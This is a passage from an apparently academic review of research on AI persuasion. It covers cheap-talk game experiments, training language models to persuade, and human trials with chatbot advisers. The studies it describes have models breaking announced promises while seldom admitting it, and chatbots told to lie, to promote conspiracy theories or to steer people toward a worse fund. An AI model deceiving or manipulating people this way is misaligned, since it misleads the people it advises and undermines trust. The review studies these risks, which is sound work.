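Developers train most language models to be honest and helpful, which may be why the models in the cheap-talk game revealed so much even when the prompt told them to pursue their own payoff. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the study didn't include models without such training for comparison. If it is right, the openness results from a particular kind of training and isn't a general property of language models, so further training could remove it.

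Training for persuasion gives a model little reason to stay honest. In Cheng and You's setup, a true message and a false one earn the same reward if they raise the receiver's score by the same amount. Cheng and You, like Liu and colleagues, penalize the model for drifting too far from its original behavior, which may preserve some of its earlier habits. Liu and colleagues also suggest asking the receiver whether it feels pressured, so that the persuader would be penalized for manipulation, but they did not include this question in their experiments. Neither study reports whether training made its persuaders less truthful. Researchers could test this by putting the trained models back into the cheap-talk game and checking whether a receiver can still recover the state.

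Openness about facts also doesn't always extend to announcements about future actions. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a public announcement about what they would do in a game, then let them choose privately. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of cases on average, with rates ranging from 29 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

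Many of these departures did no harm. In one game, a player who had announced that it would volunteer could earn a dollar by staying out, and nobody lost anything as long as someone else volunteered. Models broke their promises 73 percent of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38 percent of the time when the gain would come at the group's expense. Most of the models seldom acknowledged, when giving their reasons, that they were breaking a promise.

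The experiment probably overstates how readily models break promises they make themselves. The researchers wrote the announcements, and the prompts told the models to maximize their payouts. The rules also didn't penalize broken promises, so a player who understood cheap talk would have put little weight on the announcements. Still, the models' behavior depended heavily on the task, and a developer who tested only factual reports would have missed this.

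Messages about intentions can be useful even when nothing enforces them. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports that small models switched actions in 19 percent of rounds when they exchanged messages before each round of a repeated game, and in 64 percent when they did not. They also earned more on average with messages.

### Model receivers as stand-ins

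Researchers use language models as receivers because they are cheap and can take part in thousands of conversations, but the models are poor substitutes for ideal Bayesians. Cheng and colleagues had models act as judges and gave them testimony from historical trials over three rounds, either starting with the evidence most favorable to the prosecution or in the reverse order. A Bayesian who has seen all the evidence should reach the same verdict either way, but the models convicted more often when the prosecution's best evidence came first, even when told to follow Bayes' rule. A sender could exploit this by choosing the order of the evidence, without saying anything false or leaving anything out.

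This is also about as close as such experiments have come to testing verifiable disclosure. The judges saw real testimony that the sender couldn't alter, but they eventually saw all of it, in an order the researchers had fixed. The sender therefore couldn't withhold any testimony, and the judges never had to interpret silence. A direct test would give a model the secret number from Jin and colleagues' game and let it either report the number or say nothing. It would show whether model senders withhold low numbers, and whether model receivers are as slow as people to treat silence as bad news.

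Model receivers may be easier or harder to persuade than people. They don't get tired or embarrassed, and they have no money of their own at stake. Some agree with almost anything. Llama, Qwen and Mistral differ so much that a persuasion score for one of them can't be converted into an effect on people. Cheng and colleagues did get closer to the verdicts of historical judges by estimating each judge's errors in updating beliefs and including them in the prompt. With the stronger models, this prompt matched 5 to 9 percent more verdicts than one that described the judge's character.

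Cheng and You, like Liu and colleagues, also keep the receiver fixed during training while the sender improves over many attempts. The receiver therefore keeps interpreting messages as it did at the start, even after the sender's strategy has changed, and so loses the protection of Good's theorem. In the cheap-talk simulations, receivers that could learn came to discount a biased sender's messages. If the receivers in these persuasion experiments could do the same, some of the measured gains would probably shrink.

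## Trials of AI persuasion on people

People can learn from experience how far to trust an adviser, unlike the fixed receivers in the experiments that trained language models to persuade. How well they learn this matters because a receiver is guaranteed at least the payoff from acting on their prior only if they know the sender's strategy.

### Learning whether an adviser is reliable

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this kind of learning. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first two experiments, the researchers used a language model as the adviser, told it to argue for an assigned answer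 and allowed it to lie. In the first four discussions, the adviser was either always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question. "Feedback" means participants learned the correct answer after every conversation.

| Participants | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
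|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, feedback | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

The last two rows come from the third experiment, where the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a false answer. The gap between 48 and 38 percent could be due to chance, so an adviser's record made no detectable difference without feedback.

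With feedback, people learned something about the sender's strategy in only four rounds, but less than they should have. Among unsure participants, 61 percent still switched to the answer of an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row, compared with about 40 percent who would have switched by chance. A good Bayesian would have treated this adviser's disagreement, if anything, as evidence that the original answer was right.

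Without feedback, participants had little to learn from. Every adviser agreed with them on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two, so counting agreements could not help them tell an adviser that was always right from one that was always wrong. Trusting an unfamiliar chatbot was also fairly reasonable, because participants were wrong on 45 percent of the answers they had given with at least 90 percent confidence. On those questions, they would have done better by deferring to any independent adviser that was right more than 55 percent of the time.

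One result does look like poor inference. In the third experiment, advisers who disagreed with participants on the early questions and gave no feedback persuaded them 81 percent of the time with a true answer and 48 percent with a false one. People evidently noticed weaknesses in the false arguments, yet they trusted the adviser no less on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

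Feedback also did not reveal what the adviser wanted. Participants who had seen an adviser fail every time rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations. The difference matters to a receiver because an incompetent adviser may give bad advice on anything, while a hostile one gives it where it serves the adviser's purpose.

These experiments recorded the answers participants stated right after a conversation and did not reward correct ones. Most participants were undergraduates at one university. But the questions had correct answers, so the researchers could see when persuasion misled people. In the third experiment, every participant started the fifth question with the right answer, and 29 percent ended with the wrong one. That figure includes people who saw only a one-line hint, which was much less persuasive than a conversation.

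### Human advisers and the advantage of truth

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Over all five questions, people ended up agreeing with the model 83 percent of the time and with human advisers 65 percent. On the last question, the model succeeded 90 percent of the time if it had a perfect record and 55 percent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Many human advisers had to defend answers they did not understand, and one supported a true claim by saying that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Explanations like this may have kept them from getting credit for being right.

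Listening to advice helped participants on average here, as Good's theorem predicts for receivers who understand their advisers well enough. Their accuracy rose from 50 to 69 percent on the first four questions, where most of the advice was correct. It rose to 61 percent on the last question, where the adviser always disagreed with them and was right about half the time, so always switching or never switching would have left accuracy near 50 percent.

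True answers were easier to argue for, but not reliably. On the last question, human advisers succeeded 65 percent of the time with a true answer and 33 percent with a false one. The model's rates were 78 and 63 percent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all four experiments, the models' advantage from arguing for the truth was about 1 percentage point when participants were 50 percent confident in their own answer, and about 17 points when they were 90 percent confident. People tend to ask an AI about things they are unsure of, and in those cases the models were almost as persuasive when arguing for a false answer.

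### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had strong reasons to persuade well. In three of its four studies, British participants rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with someone arguing for it, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The shifts in the table are relative to those of people who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

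| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching gave debaters about eight hours to practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. No human persuader in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

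Most of the AI's lead seems to have come from the amount of text it produced. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants were bad at screening these claims. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants hardly rated a partner who made more false claims as more dishonest. A receiver who allowed for the sender choosing which claims to present would have discounted even the true ones.

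In the fourth study, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. The donations were real but small, and the result does not show whether donors were worse off by their own standards, since someone who learns that a charity does more good than they thought has a sound reason to give more.

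The effects faded within months. In a follow-up five to ten months after the policy studies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### What makes a political chatbot persuasive

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), varied the AI instead of its opponents. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Prompts and training methods made a larger difference, but they often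 made the models less accurate.

| Change to the AI | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | +2.3 | With the newer GPT-4o, accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent compared with other prompts |
| Picking the reply that another model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | Down 2.2 percentage points |
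| Newer version of GPT-4o, compared with an older one | +3.5 | Down 12.5 percentage points |
| Training on conversations that had persuaded people (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | Up 4.9 percentage points |

Selecting replies for predicted persuasion slightly reduced accuracy. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The falsehoods may therefore be a by-product of producing many claims quickly rather than a cause of persuasion. The most persuasive combination of settings produced an estimated shift of 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

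This study also measured stated opinion, and about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Its fact-checks measured how accurate the information was, but not whether people weighed it sensibly.

*Just the Facts* (2026) gives better evidence that people respond to content. Its AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points when it could offer facts and counterarguments but was not told to persuade, about as much as when it was. When it could not use facts, the reduction was only 3.8 points. Pressure or rapport alone would not produce this pattern. The facts in such conversations also support the true view, so most of the shift could be a reasonable response to information.

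### What a shift in belief can show

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The size of a shift in belief is not enough to tell them apart, because even rational receivers can change their minds a lot, on average, about a single question.

But theory does restrict the direction. Suppose that state θ is true and the receiver gave it probability p beforehand. Message m arrives with probability σ(m|θ), and by Bayes' rule it produces the posterior pσ(m|θ)/Pr(m), where Pr(m) is the probability the receiver gave to that message. The average posterior for the true state is therefore

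p × Σₘ σ(m|θ)² / Pr(m)

The sum is at least one by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because σ(m|θ) and Pr(m) each add up to one over all messages. So if the receiver knows the sender's strategy, its belief in the truth cannot fall on average, even if its prior was badly wrong. For example, the van dealer describes one in three faulty vans as sound. Buyers who are shown only faulty vans start out 60 percent sure of a fault. Two-thirds of them become certain of it and one-third drop to 33 percent, for an average of 78 percent.

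This makes average movement toward falsehood much more informative than a large shift. The movement has to appear across many questions, because the evidence on any one question may happen to mislead. Jones and colleagues' third experiment meets this test fairly well. When participants began with a confident, correct answer, conversations moved their confidence an average of 39 points toward a false answer. Some of that shift may be noise, because the researchers picked each person's highest rating, but one-line hints moved confidence only half as far.

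Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They gave models permission to lie and had them argue for or against conspiracy theories that nearly 4,000 Americans were unsure about. The models substantially raised belief as well as lowering it, and arguing against the theories was not consistently more effective than arguing for them. If most of these theories are false, a receiver who knew the sender's strategy would avoid this kind of rise in belief. Later corrections reversed the rise, and telling the model to be accurate made it much less able to promote the theories.

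In both cases the receivers may have updated their beliefs sensibly but from a mistaken view of the sender, since few people expect a chatbot to have instructions to lie. The policy studies give weaker evidence either way, because policy questions have no agreed right answer and people's opinions on them depend on values as well as facts.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) removed much of this ambiguity by having participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of optimal choices by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. If both kinds of chatbot were equally common, people who talked to one would choose the better fund slightly less often than people who had no chatbot. Good's theorem rules out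 this loss for an ideal receiver. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered choices, but significantly less than the chatbots did.

The chatbot had just as much influence when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Ignorance of the sender's aims therefore cannot fully explain the harm. Participants either failed to work out what the bank's interest implied for the advice or could not compare the funds well enough to resist the advice. The experiment measured choices rather than opinions, but the funds were virtual, and it does not show how people would learn from their losses.

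### Telling people what the AI wants

Disclosure worked better in political conversations. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested it on 60 British policy issues on which earlier research had found AI especially persuasive. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue by an estimated 2 points or more, while a simple label did little. This fits the theory, in which the receiver needs to know the sender's aims.

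A warning can also make people less receptive to useful advice. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 percent, and people argued back more. They were like the homeowner who overestimates the roofer's bias. A political party could exploit this by accusing an accurate source of bias.

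People may also listen differently simply because they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote every reply but some participants believed their partner was human. Those who thought it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade something that could not change its view. Arguing back may also help by exposing a weak case. In the first trials of the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, false answers lost ground to true ones as confidence rose, but only when people could converse with the adviser.

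### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most of these trials paid people to interact with a persuader. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary chatbot use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

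| | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation was devoted to the policy, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise. This difference in exposure may explain most of the difference in results, so the comparison does not show that people resist hidden persuasion better than open persuasion. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political debate. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in surveys of 19,145 people. The same caution applies to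 this result, because an advertisement can reach voters who would never agree to discuss politics with a chatbot.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that laboratory persuasion has not carried over to the real world at all. That seems too strong, since covert campaigns are hard to detect and their effects are even harder to measure, but the field experiment gives the view some support.

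The field experiment measured attitudes toward a single policy, not whether users ended up worse off or whether the few who changed their minds had good reasons. Its covert chatbot argued against each user's existing view, so its effects on supporters and opponents would partly cancel out. A chatbot that pushed everyone the same way could matter more in a close vote, even with an average effect as small as 1 point.
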